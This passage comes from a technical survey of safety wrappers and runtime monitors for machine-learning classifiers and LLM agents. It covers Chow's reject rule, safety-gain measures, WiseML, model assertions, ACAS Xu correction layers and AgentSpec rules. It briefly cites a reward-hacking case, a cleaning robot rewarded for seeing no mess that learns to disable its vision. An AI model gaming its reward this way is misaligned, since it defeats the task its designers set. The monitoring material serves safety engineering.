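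Many wrappers also have an adjustable threshold, and each setting gives a different table. Plotting the accuracy of delivered predictions against the share rejected gives what Hendrickx and colleagues call an accuracy-reject curve. Two wrappers are easiest to compare at the same rejection rate, because otherwise the one that rejects more predictions may look better for that reason alone.

### What a rejection is worth

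The advice in the 2025 version of *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* is to concentrate on coverage while making sure that precision is "high enough". How high is that? The answer depends on costs. Let $C_e$ be the cost of a delivered error and $C_r$ the cost of a rejection, and let a correct delivered label cost nothing. The average cost per input is $\varepsilon C_e$ without the wrapper and $\varepsilon_w C_e + \phi C_r$ with it. The wrapper therefore saves money, or lives, if

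$$\phi_m C_e > \phi\, C_r, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \frac{\phi_m}{\phi} > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

For the decision tree, the wrapper is worth having if a rejection causes less than about 60% as much work as an error. If an analyst takes five minutes to check a rejected record and a wrong label causes an hour's work on average, the wrapper easily meets this condition, and a precision of 10% would have been enough.

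That calculation covers a whole batch of rejections together. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out how to decide separately for each input whether to reject it. Chow (1957) was designing a machine to recognise printed characters, and he weighted errors, rejections and correct readings. He returned to the problem in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), and the resulting rule is now called Chow's rule.

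Suppose that, for a given input, the most probable class has probability $p$. If the system delivers that class, it is wrong with probability $1 - p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_e$. If the system rejects, the cost is $C_r$ for certain. Rejecting is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_e > C_r$, so the rule is to reject when

$$p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

No other rule has a lower average cost, because this one picks the lower-cost option for every input. When the two costs are equal, the system can take either option.

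If an error is five times as bad as a rejection, the threshold is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. Anyone who uses the 0.8 threshold that Zoppi and colleagues tried is in effect accepting this ratio. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so if a rejection is more than half as bad as an error, the best policy is to answer every time.

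Chow's 1970 paper also shows that designers can compute the error rate directly from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Suppose they lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79, and the share of rejected inputs falls from 12.0% to 11.5%. The extra 0.5% of inputs that now get an answer each have an error probability of between 20% and 21%. The residual misclassification probability therefore rises by about 0.1 percentage points. Adding up all such steps, beginning with a threshold so strict that it tolerates no doubt at all, gives the full error rate. If $R(t)$ is the share of inputs rejected when the system tolerates error probabilities up to $t$, then

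$$\varepsilon_w(t) = -\int_0^t s\, dR(s)$$

The formula doesn't use true labels, so it is useful for a system in service, where nobody knows the right answers. However, it assumes that the probabilities are accurate.

Sometimes nobody can assign a cost to a rejection. Franc and colleagues mention cases where the costs of errors and rejections come in different physical units, as injuries and minutes of delay would. The designer can then set a maximum error rate among delivered labels and maximize the number of answers, or set the share of inputs that must get an answer and minimize errors. The second option makes sense when a team of analysts can check only so many rejected cases a day. Franc and colleagues proved that both formulations lead to the same sort of rule as a fixed rejection cost, which rejects an input if its expected loss is above some threshold. The three formulations differ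 only in how they set the threshold and how they treat inputs that fall exactly on it. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with the solution for both a fixed cost and a capped rejection rate.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

Chow's rule requires the true probability that a prediction is correct, but a classifier only estimates it. A classifier is calibrated if its estimates match how often its predictions are correct. For example, 90% of the predictions it gives a probability of 0.9 should be correct.

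If the penalty is 100 for an error and 20 for a rejection, the threshold is 0.8. This example uses batches of 1,000 predictions that all have the same reported probability.

| Reported probability | Share actually right | Decision under the rule | Resulting cost | Cost of the opposite decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | Deliver | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.90 | 70% | Deliver | 30,000 | 20,000 |
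| 0.70 | 70% | Reject | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.70 | 95% | Reject | 20,000 | 5,000 |

When the reported probability is accurate, the rule picks the decision with the lower expected loss. In the second row, the classifier is overconfident, and the system delivers 300 errors that it should have withheld. In the last row, the classifier is underconfident, and the wrapper discards 950 correct answers to avoid 50 wrong ones.

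The rule doesn't need exact probabilities, only estimates that fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96. So if a classifier is consistently overconfident, its developers can move the threshold and leave the estimates alone. For example, if predictions reported at 0.95 are right 80% of the time, they can set the threshold at 0.95 instead of 0.8. This works only if the classifier gives lower estimates to predictions that are more likely to be wrong.

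An uneven distortion is harder to correct. Suppose that, among predictions with a reported probability of 0.9, those labeled "attack" are right 95% of the time and those labeled "normal" only 70%. With 1,000 of each, delivering them all costs 35,000 and rejecting them all costs 40,000. Delivering the "attack" labels and rejecting the "normal" ones costs only 25,000, but no single threshold can separate them, because their reported probabilities are the same. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds don't correct for differences within a class, such as between signs photographed in sunshine and in snow. According to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the probabilities are particularly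 hard to estimate with deep neural networks, which are the usual choice for images.

### From wrong labels to harm

The measures so far count every error equally. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) argue in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that some errors matter more than others in many critical systems. For example, a car that misreads a stop sign as a 30 limit may drive into a junction, which is more dangerous than driving too slowly after misreading a 30 limit as a 20. They propose scoring what happens to the whole system after a prediction. The safety return is high if no harm follows, and the mission return is high if the system carries out its task.

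They compare the average scores of the classifier alone, the classifier with its monitor, and an imaginary perfect classifier:

- Safety gain is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety return of the perfect classifier minus the safety return with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

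A monitor removes part of the unmonitored classifier's hazard, called the safety gain, and leaves the rest, called the residual hazard.

The simplest scoring gives a delivered error a safety return of 0, gives a needless rejection a mission return of 0, and sets every other return to 1. The three measures then reduce to entries in the outcome table. Safety gain is $\phi_m$ (0.074 for the decision tree), residual hazard is $\varepsilon_w$ (0.074) and availability cost is $\phi_c$ (0.050).

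A positive safety gain doesn't prove that a monitor detects anything. Guerin and colleagues tried the simple scoring on a small image classifier, using test photographs whose brightness they had altered. One of their two monitors had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. The classifier was therefore wrong on 32.5% of the images (0.074 + 0.251), and the monitor rejected 22.8% of them (0.074 + 0.154). Rejecting images at random at that rate would have produced the same safety gain on average, since $0.228 \times 0.325 = 0.074$. The other monitor did slightly better than chance, with a precision of 38% compared with 32.5% for random rejection. Guerin and colleagues built both monitors to demonstrate the measures and did not claim they were good.

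They also warn that researchers often score a monitor by whether it recognises altered images, without checking whether the classifier got them wrong. This scoring counts altered images as hazards even when the classifier labels them correctly, and unaltered images as safe even when it gets them wrong. Their own classifier was wrong on 21% of the unaltered test images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates detecting unfamiliar inputs from detecting model errors, because a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones.

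The three measures are more informative when errors are weighted by severity. Suppose a sign reader makes 100 errors in 10,000 readings. In 80 of them it reads a 30 speed-limit sign as a 20, with a harm of 0.1 each, and in the other 20 it reads a stop sign as a 30, with a harm of 1 each. The total harm is 28. Two wrappers each reject 50 of the errors, along with 50 correct readings.

| | Wrapper A | Wrapper B |
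|---|---|---|
| Mild errors rejected | 45 | 32 |
| Severe errors rejected | 5 | 18 |
| Coverage | 50% | 50% |
| Rejection precision | 50% | 50% |
| Harm removed (safety gain × 10,000) | 9.5 | 21.2 |
| Harm remaining (residual hazard × 10,000) | 18.5 | 6.8 |

These wrappers have the same outcome table, yet wrapper A leaves almost three times as much harm. Whether a wrapper should reject a label also depends on how severe the possible error is. Suppose a rejection has a loss of 5, reading a stop sign as a 30 has a loss of 100, and reading a 30 as a 20 has a loss of 10. If the reader assigns probability 0.85 to "30" and 0.15 to "stop", delivering "30" has an expected loss of 15, so the wrapper should reject it. If the reader assigns 0.85 to "20" and 0.15 to "30", delivering "20" has an expected loss of 1.5, so the wrapper should let it through. A single threshold on the top probability would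 either accept both readings or reject both.

### When one rejection affects everything after it

The outcome table also treats each prediction as a separate event, even though a car that brakes after one prediction stays stopped for the next ones. Guerin and colleagues studied this problem in a driving simulator. In their scenario, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and a car with a pedestrian detector has to brake in time. Their monitor raised an alert if the image lost contrast or if a detection appeared implausibly between frames, and any alert triggered the emergency brake. They ran the scenario 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare, and scored the monitor in two ways.

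| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and raised few false alarms. It prevented half of the accidents, but cut driving time by 80 percentage points. The simulation ended each run at the first emergency stop, so one false alarm eliminated all of the remaining frames. If 6.5% of frames produced a false alarm independently of each other, a car would have only about a 3% chance of getting through 50 frames without one. In practice, false alarms come in clusters and a car could start again, so the 80-point drop is probably too pessimistic. Still, a false-alarm rate that looks small per prediction can make a vehicle unusable. *Explaining Unreliable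 Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which applies the same three measures to another monitor, also counts unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability.

A needless rejection can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues' last example is a drone that has lost track of its position and must land in a city. A neural network proposes landing zones, and a monitor re-examines each one at higher resolution and rejects it if it seems to contain a road or a building. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when scored on unsafe zones alone, but only about a third when scored on where the drone ended up, because rejecting a good zone sometimes left only worse ones. On some images, the drone would have been safer without the monitor. In Chow's terms, the cost of a rejection here includes the danger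 of the parachute landing, so it varies with what lies below the drone in each image.

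## What can a wrapper check when correct behaviour can be written as a rule?

Engineers can write many rules about what a sign reader, a flight computer or a household robot must never output, even though nobody can write a rule that identifies photographs of a 30 km/h sign. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends dividing a system in a similar way, with learned components doing the jobs that are hard to express as rules, such as recognising objects in images, and explicit logic handling high-level decisions, which engineers can inspect. Run-time checks can then stop a learned component's failures from spreading to the rest of the system.

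### Kinds of rule

The simplest rules limit a value to a fixed range or to what is physically possible. A car moving at 50 km/h travels less than half a metre between two frames of a video shot at 30 frames a second. If an object detector places the same car ten metres further on in the next frame, at least one of the two positions is wrong. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) uses a related check on a street camera. It fires when the detector's boxes for three vehicles largely overlap, which rarely happens in real traffic.

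Consistency rules compare outputs with each other. European cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Kang and colleagues therefore flag a heart-rhythm classifier if its output changes from one class to another and back within 30 seconds. Another of their checks compares detections from two sensors on a car, a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). It projects the boxes from the lidar's detector onto the camera image and counts those that match no box from the camera's detector. If there are any, at least one of the detectors is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

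Other rules restrict what a component may do in a given state. A driverless bus may open its doors at a stop but not while it is moving, so a wrapper has to read the bus's speed as well as the command.

A watchdog timer enforces a limit on execution time with a counter, often in separate hardware, that runs down to zero unless the program resets it. Suppose a sign classifier normally takes 40 milliseconds per image and the speed controller can wait at most 100. The program starts the counter at 100 milliseconds with each image and resets it when the label is ready. If the classifier hangs, the counter reaches zero, and the watchdog restarts the processor or notifies the controller that no label is coming.

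The watchdog's counter must be reset only when the classifier finishes its work. A background routine that resets it at fixed intervals may keep doing so after the classifier has frozen. A watchdog also checks only timing, so a classifier that returns "80" for every image within 40 milliseconds will never trigger it.

### Turning a rule into a monitor

A rule about several moments in time requires a monitor with some memory. Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi (2018), in *Keeping Intelligence under Control*, give the example that if a vehicle's left turn signal is on, the vehicle must turn left within 10 seconds. In temporal logic, this is

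$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{signal} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 10}\ \text{turn})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}_{\le 10}$ means "at some moment within the next 10 seconds".

A machine with three states can monitor this formula. It starts in "idle". When the signal comes on and the car isn't turning, the machine moves to "waiting" and stores a deadline 10 seconds ahead. If the car turns left in time, the machine goes back to "idle". If the deadline passes first, it moves to "violated" and stays there. The table shows the machine's states during a short drive.

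| Time (s) | Left signal | Turning left | State of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | no | idle |
| 4 | on | no | waiting, deadline 14 |
| 9 | on | yes | idle |
| 12 | off | no | idle |
| 20 | on | no | waiting, deadline 30 |
| 26 | off | no | waiting, deadline 30 |
| 31 | off | no | violated |

The monitor stores only its state and one deadline, however long the drive. It needs few computing resources and implements the formula exactly. But the car did nothing dangerous in this example. The driver cancelled the turn at 26 seconds, and the formula has no exception for cancelled turns, so whoever wrote the rule has to add one.

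The monitor can't report a violation before 31 seconds, and it can never report that the rule is satisfied, because the driver may signal again later. Many monitors therefore have a third verdict, "inconclusive", which applies to the first six rows. Mallozzi and colleagues also mention a four-valued version that divides inconclusive cases into those that will presumably conform to the rule and those that will presumably violate it, which would distinguish "idle" from "waiting". If the rule required only that the car eventually turn left, with no time limit, no recording could violate it, because the car might still turn later.

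The verdict at 31 seconds is also useless to a wrapper, because there is no output left to block. Blocking outputs can enforce a prohibition but not a duty to act. If the rule instead forbids a left turn unless the signal has been on for three seconds, a wrapper can check the signal when the software requests the turn and refuse the request if the signal hasn't been on long enough. To enforce the original rule, the wrapper would have to steer the car itself or predict the violation early enough for something else to prevent it.

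### WiseML

Mallozzi and colleagues propose WiseML, a system that would predict violations in this way. It is for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A driving agent might earn reward for staying in the middle of the lane and keeping to the desired speed. A separate monitor stores the agent's invariants, such as staying on the road and keeping a certain distance from other vehicles.

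When the agent selects an action, the monitor predicts its likely effect using a simplified model of the car and its surroundings, updated with sensor readings. If the model predicts that the action will break an invariant, the monitor blocks it and sends feedback that changes the agent's reward. The agent should then learn to propose fewer forbidden actions.

A separate monitor applies its prohibitions whatever the agent has learned. Designers could put the invariants into the reward instead, but training optimises average performance, which guarantees nothing in rare situations. A badly designed reward can also have odd results. Mallozzi and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess, and learns to disable its vision.

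The quality of the prediction depends on the model. Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between the models engineers build at design time and the real world. A more detailed model reduces the gap but takes longer to evaluate. In one example from Mallozzi and colleagues, the light may turn red while a thorough monitor is still computing whether the car can cross a junction within two seconds. In another, a faster monitor may check that a pedestrian is clear of the road but miss the bulky object the pedestrian is carrying. Their paper sets out a design and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether any setting is both fast and accurate enough for driving.

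### Contracts for a model

In ordinary software, programmers have long written "contracts", which list the conditions that must hold before and after a piece of code runs. In *MLGuard*, Wong, Barnett and colleagues (2023) propose contracts for machine-learning models. The developer writes a contract in a structured text file, and a generator produces a wrapper that checks whether the contract is met. Their sample contract is for a classifier that detects epileptic seizures in EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

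| Condition | When the wrapper checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The recording has the expected format, with standard electrode positions and 256 measurements a second | Before the model runs | The wrapper raises an exception |
| The recording resembles the training data | Before the model runs | The wrapper logs a warning |
| The class probabilities add up to one | After the model runs | The wrapper raises an exception |

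The input format matters because the model will return an answer even when the format is wrong. For example, a brain wave that repeats four times a second takes up 32 measurements per cycle in a recording made at 128 measurements a second. A model trained at 256 measurements a second would process it as a wave that repeats eight times a second.

The condition on the probabilities is much weaker. Softmax always produces probabilities that add up to one, so checking their sum can detect a corrupted file or a programming error but not a wrong diagnosis. Checking whether a recording resembles the training data is more relevant to the diagnosis, but no exact rule can do this. The generated wrapper instead uses a second trained model and acts when that model is at least 95% confident of a mismatch. In the sample contract, the wrapper then only logs a warning, so the doubtful label still reaches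 the doctor. A developer who wants a safety wrapper in the strict sense would have to change that line to an exception. When Wong and colleagues published MLGuard, it was a proposal, with experiments and industry trials planned.

### Model assertions

Kang and colleagues tested their rules on trained models. They call these rules model assertions, after the assertions programmers put into ordinary code to stop the program or report an error when a condition fails. A model assertion is a short function that reads a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score. A score of zero means it detected no problem. Each of the six they tested took at most 60 lines of code.

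For each assertion, researchers picked 50 random cases in which it had fired and checked by hand whether the model was wrong. The model was wrong in all 50 cases for three of the assertions, including the heart-rhythm check and the check for overlapping vehicles. The lowest error rate was 88%, for an assertion that fires when an object appears in a video and vanishes again too quickly.

These figures estimate rejection precision from samples of 50, so even when all 50 alarms were correct, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 94%. One of the perfect scores came from television news footage that the researchers' contacts had supplied because they knew it was problematic, which makes real errors easier to find. A sample of only alarms also can't be used to measure coverage, because it leaves out every error for which no assertion fired.

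The assertions caught errors that a confidence threshold would miss. In the street video, some of the wrong detections they flagged were at the 94th percentile of confidence, so a wrapper that relied on confidence alone would have had to reject about 94% of all detections to catch them. A detector can report a car in one frame and no car in the next with equal confidence, but the two outputs together are implausible.

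Many consistency rules can detect an error only after later outputs arrive. If a car is visible in the first frame, missing in the second and back in the third, the wrapper needs the third frame to detect the error in the second. To catch the error before the output is used, the wrapper could hold back each output for one frame, or 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. For the heart-rhythm rule, it would have to hold back a new diagnosis for up to 30 seconds. That may be fine for a report to a cardiologist but not for a device that must respond at once.

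### Correcting an output instead of blocking it

A rule can sometimes show what the output should have been. When a car vanishes for a single frame, the software of Kang and colleagues can insert it at the average of its positions in the neighbouring frames. When a tracked object briefly changes class, it proposes the object's most common class. Using such corrections as training labels, with no new human labels, raised the street-video detector's score from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 on a standard measure of object detection.

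Correction is more attractive at run time when the surrounding system can't do without an answer. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) argue that it would be unacceptable for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, to stop with an error message, because it must react in real time with no pilot on board.

ACAS Xu was designed as a two-gigabyte table that lists the best manoeuvre for each situation. Many drones' computers can't hold a table that large, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Because an approximation can go wrong where the table doesn't, other researchers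 wrote ten safety rules for the networks. Under one rule, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

Leino and colleagues add a "self-correcting layer" after the network's last layer. It handles rules that combine a condition on the input with a required order among the scores, which covers nine of the ten. For each input, the layer does the following:

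1. It determines which rules apply to this input.
2. If the scores already satisfy them, it passes the scores on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it looks for an order of the classes that satisfies every applicable rule, and tries orders that keep the network's top class before any others.
4. It rearranges the existing scores to fit that order.
5. If no order satisfies all the rules, it returns no answer.

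Another ACAS Xu rule is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The paper works through this example:

| Advisory | Network's score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

The top advisory is still "weak left". The lower scores matter because ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible aircraft positions before it picks a manoeuvre, since its sensors are imprecise.

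Leino and colleagues prove that their correction layer produces an output that satisfies the rules whenever such an output exists, and that it keeps the network's top class whenever the rules allow it. So if the rules never exclude the right answer, the layer never makes a correct prediction wrong. It withholds an answer only where the rules contradict each other. For example, if one rule requires a left turn for bearings up to zero degrees and another requires a right turn from zero degrees upwards, no output satisfies both at exactly zero.

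Without the layer, 36 of the 45 networks broke at least one of their rules for some input. With it, all 45 were guaranteed to comply, and accuracy stayed at 100%. However, the original training data weren't public, so the test labels came from the networks themselves, which made the networks' original accuracy 100% by construction. The layer never had to change a network's top advisory on the test inputs. The test therefore shows that the layer leaves correct outputs alone, which the proof already guarantees, but not how good its replacements are.

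An output can comply with a rule and still be wrong. Leino and colleagues tested a rule on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes in 20 groups of five, such as types of fish. The rule required a network's five highest-scoring classes to come from the same group as its top class. The original network broke this rule on about 98% of images, and the network with a correcting layer never did. But the layer didn't change any predicted labels, because the rule always permits the network's own top class. If the network labels a lawnmower as a shark, the corrected output still ranks shark first, followed by the other four fish.

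The layer took between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds per input. This time hardly depends on the size of the network, because the layer reads only the network's input and output. But the networks themselves are so fast that prediction time still rose about sixfold for an image network with 24 million parameters and about twelvefold for one with a million.

### When enforcing a rule costs accuracy

In *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier*, Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda (2022) analysed how correcting a classifier's predictions affects its error rate. Their "concurrent verifier" checks whether a requirement allows each prediction for its input. It passes on allowed predictions unchanged and replaces any other with an allowed class, such as the one with the highest score. With $K$ classes, the verifier needs at most $K$ checks per input.

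Suppose every input has exactly one right answer, and let $r$ be the probability that this answer breaks the rule. If the classifier's error probability is $\varepsilon$ without the verifier and $\varepsilon_v$ with it, then

$$r \;\le\; \varepsilon_v \;\le\; \varepsilon + r$$

The lower limit holds because the verifier never returns a forbidden answer, so it is always wrong when the right answer is forbidden. The upper limit holds because the verifier changes a prediction only if the rule forbids it, so it can make a correct prediction wrong only when the right answer is forbidden.

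For example, a sign reader might misread 5% of signs in towns, and a verifier might enforce the rule that no limit in a town exceeds 50 km/h. If 1% of the signs are exceptions, such as an 80 km/h limit on an urban motorway, the error rate with the verifier is between 1% and 6%. It is 6% if the reader alone would have read every exception correctly and the verifier corrects none of its mistakes. If there are no exceptions, the verifier can't increase the error rate.

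On the urban motorway, where the rule is mistaken, a blocking wrapper with the same rule would withhold the label (an omission), while the correcting verifier would deliver a wrong one, such as 50 (a content failure). Correction can also fail when the rule is sound. In a two-class problem, ruling out the wrong answer leaves only the right one, but in ACAS Xu, ruling out "clear of conflict" leaves four advisories, and the rule doesn't determine which of them avoids the collision.

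Developers can also lose accuracy by choosing a model before they attach the verifier. Nishino and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, illustrated here with made-up numbers. In a task with two classes, model A is wrong on 5% of inputs and model B is wrong on a different 4%. The rule forbids exactly A's wrong answers. B is more accurate on its own, but with the verifier attached, A makes no errors and B is still wrong on 4% of inputs. Developers can avoid choosing the worse model by comparing candidates with the verifier attached.

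If the rules are known before training, developers can also train with the verifier in place. Nishino and colleagues show that this does not worsen several standard upper bounds on the gap between training error and error on new inputs. Training error may still rise, because any verified model gets an example wrong if the example's label breaks a rule.

### Rules for language-model agents

Developers now apply the same kind of rule to agents built on large language models, which plan and carry out actions such as running code or sending money. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each one has a trigger, a list of conditions to check (the predicates) and an enforcement action:

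```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. The agent plans a transfer, which triggers the rule before any money moves. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition is true if Bob isn't on the list of verified family members. In that case, the agent must ask the user to confirm the transfer.

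AgentSpec can enforce a rule in four ways: end the task, ask the user, carry out an action specified by the rule's author, or report the violation to the language model and have it plan something else. For example, the action specified in a rule for self-driving cars sets new distances for following, yielding and overtaking when the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres.

To test the code rules, Wang and colleagues gave an agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and AgentSpec flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper claims over 90%, which matches the data if one leaves out two categories in which the agent ran code without the flaw it had been told to include (333 of 364). Acting as the user, the researchers inspected the flagged programs, stopped 275 and allowed 58 as harmless, so about 83% of the alarms were justified. Coverage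 varied a lot by category. The rules flagged all 26 attempts to read a risky website but only 3 of 25 side-channel programs, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through the time a calculation takes.

In a second test, an agent received household tasks for a robot. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, and with them it completed none in any of the ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, so it can water a houseplant but can't empty a mug over a laptop. For self-driving cars, Wang and colleagues adopted rules from an earlier project, and the cars obeyed the law in every run of the scenarios tested.

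The researchers wrote the code rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks that they then tested, so the results show how well rules catch dangers that someone has anticipated. They also had OpenAI's model o1 write rules from a few examples, and tested those rules on cases o1 hadn't been shown. The generated rules flagged 87% of the risky code. For the household robot, their precision was 96%, but they caught only 71% of the dangerous cases. In the driving tests, they prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

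Wang and colleagues report an overhead of milliseconds, which is small compared with the time a language model needs to plan an action. That figure can hardly include the wait for a user's answer. Asking the model for a new plan also requires another call to it.

### What a rule leaves open

A rule guarantees only what it states, which may not be much. The ACAS Xu rule about an intruder directly ahead forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict". It applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Two aircraft approaching head-on at those speeds cross that 300-foot range in less than 0.16 seconds. At 1,850 feet, this rule allows "clear of conflict". Within the range, it still allows the other four advisories, so a turn into the intruder's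 path would satisfy it.

The guarantee also depends on the rule having accurate inputs. If the intruder is 1,750 feet away and a faulty sensor reports 1,850, the self-correcting layer works as proved and still lets the wrong advisory through. AgentSpec's transfer rule will likewise approve a payment to the wrong Bob if someone has put him on the family list by mistake. Designers can add consistency rules for the inputs, such as a comparison between two distance sensors, but if both sensors have the same fault, they will report the same wrong distance.

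## What can a wrapper check when no rule gives the right answer?

A rule can exclude some labels, but it can't establish whether the sign in a photograph really shows "80". For that, a wrapper has to rely on indirect signs, which accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose the sign reader labels an image "80". A wrapper might have any of these reasons to doubt the label:

- The image is unlike the training data, for example because snow covers half the sign.
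- The class probabilities are spread out, with 0.45 for "80" and 0.40 for "30".
- Other models, given the same image, return "30".
- Nearby inputs receive other labels. If the image shifts by two pixels, the label changes to "30".

Low confidence, disagreement between models and unfamiliar input can each occur without the others, and none of them proves an error. A classifier can give "80" a probability of 0.99 for a snow-covered speed-limit sign, and five models trained on the same photographs can all make the same mistake. A classifier may also label an unfamiliar image correctly.

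Researchers often divide uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the situation itself. If mud covers the first digit on a speed-limit sign, "30" and "80" are both possible, and more training data won't help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as having too few training photographs of snowy signs, and more data would reduce it. In their 2023 paper on the wrapper SPROUT, Zoppi and colleagues wrote that their measures quantify the epistemic part. The successor paper, *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026), states only that such measures typically capture total uncertainty. The later statement is easier to defend, because mud and snow can both spread the classifier's probabilities across several answers.

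### Where the check sits

In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi and colleagues describe four ways to attach such checks to a single classifier.

A self-checking classifier computes its own trust score while it works, for example from the distance between an input and the decision boundary. The researchers did not test this arrangement because widely used algorithms don't come with a dedicated score of this kind.

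An input check examines the input first and can reject it without running the classifier. It is well suited to detecting unfamiliar data, and it can also look for damaged or manipulated images. Some checks repair an image by removing noise, then pass the clean version to the classifier. But many classifiers tolerate a little noise, so a check that rejects every flawed image will also withhold many correct labels.

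An input check doesn't use the classifier's answer, so it rejects the same inputs whichever classifier it guards. In one test on network traffic, Zoppi and colleagues put the same input check in front of a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats all features as independent. The check rejected 22.2% of inputs in both cases. The decision tree was wrong on 44% of the rejected inputs, but naive Bayes was wrong on only 7% of them. Because naive Bayes was wrong on 27% of all inputs, rejecting inputs at random would have caught more of its errors.

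The simplest of the four arrangements checks only the class probabilities, so it can catch an error only when the classifier gives the wrong prediction a low probability. With a threshold of 0.8, this output check rejected none of the decision tree's predictions on any of three datasets, although the tree was wrong on between 6% and 13% of inputs. This is probably because the library's default settings keep splitting the training examples until every leaf, or end point of the tree, contains a single class, so the tree gives every prediction a probability of 1.

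A full wrapper can use information from before, during and after the prediction. In these experiments, it combined the input check with the output check, and for the decision tree this did no better than the input check alone. More elaborate versions run other classifiers or inspect the model's internals. Checking for the third and fourth signs usually requires a full wrapper, because detecting a disagreement means comparing the classifier's answer with something computed from the input.

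### SPROUT's measures of the input and the probabilities

SPROUT is a full black-box wrapper that needs only labels and class probabilities from the classifier, as Zoppi and Bargiotti explain in *SPROUT*, their description of the published software. It computes up to nine uncertainty measures, UM1 to UM9, and a second program, the adjudicator, turns them into one decision.

In an invented example, a classifier labels a record of network traffic as "normal", "scan" or "flood" from its ten features, such as the number of packets sent. The record comes from an attacker who is scanning for open connections, but the classifier gives "normal" a probability of 0.70, "scan" 0.25 and "flood" 0.05, so it wrongly returns "normal".

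Two of the measures look for unfamiliar inputs and ignore the classifier. UM1 checks each feature against the range that was usual in training. For every class $i$ and feature $j$, SPROUT computes the average $\mu_{ij}$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_{ij}$, a measure of how widely the values vary. UM1 is the share of the $f$ features that fall outside the range, for the class that fits best:

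$$\mathrm{UM1} = \min_i\ \frac{1}{f}\ \#\{\,j : x_j \notin [\mu_{ij} - w\sigma_{ij},\ \mu_{ij} + w\sigma_{ij}]\,\}$$

Suppose six of the record's ten features fall outside the range for "normal", four for "scan" and eight for "flood". UM1 is then 0.4. It would be useful to know that "scan" fits better than "normal", but UM1 keeps only the number.

In the formula, $w$ multiplies the standard deviation. Khokhar and colleagues set it to 0.9 and call it a confidence level, which wrongly suggests that the range contains 90% of values. If a feature follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the average cover only about 63% of values. An ordinary record would therefore have around 37% of its features outside the range for its own class, so a UM1 of 0.4 does not indicate a problem.

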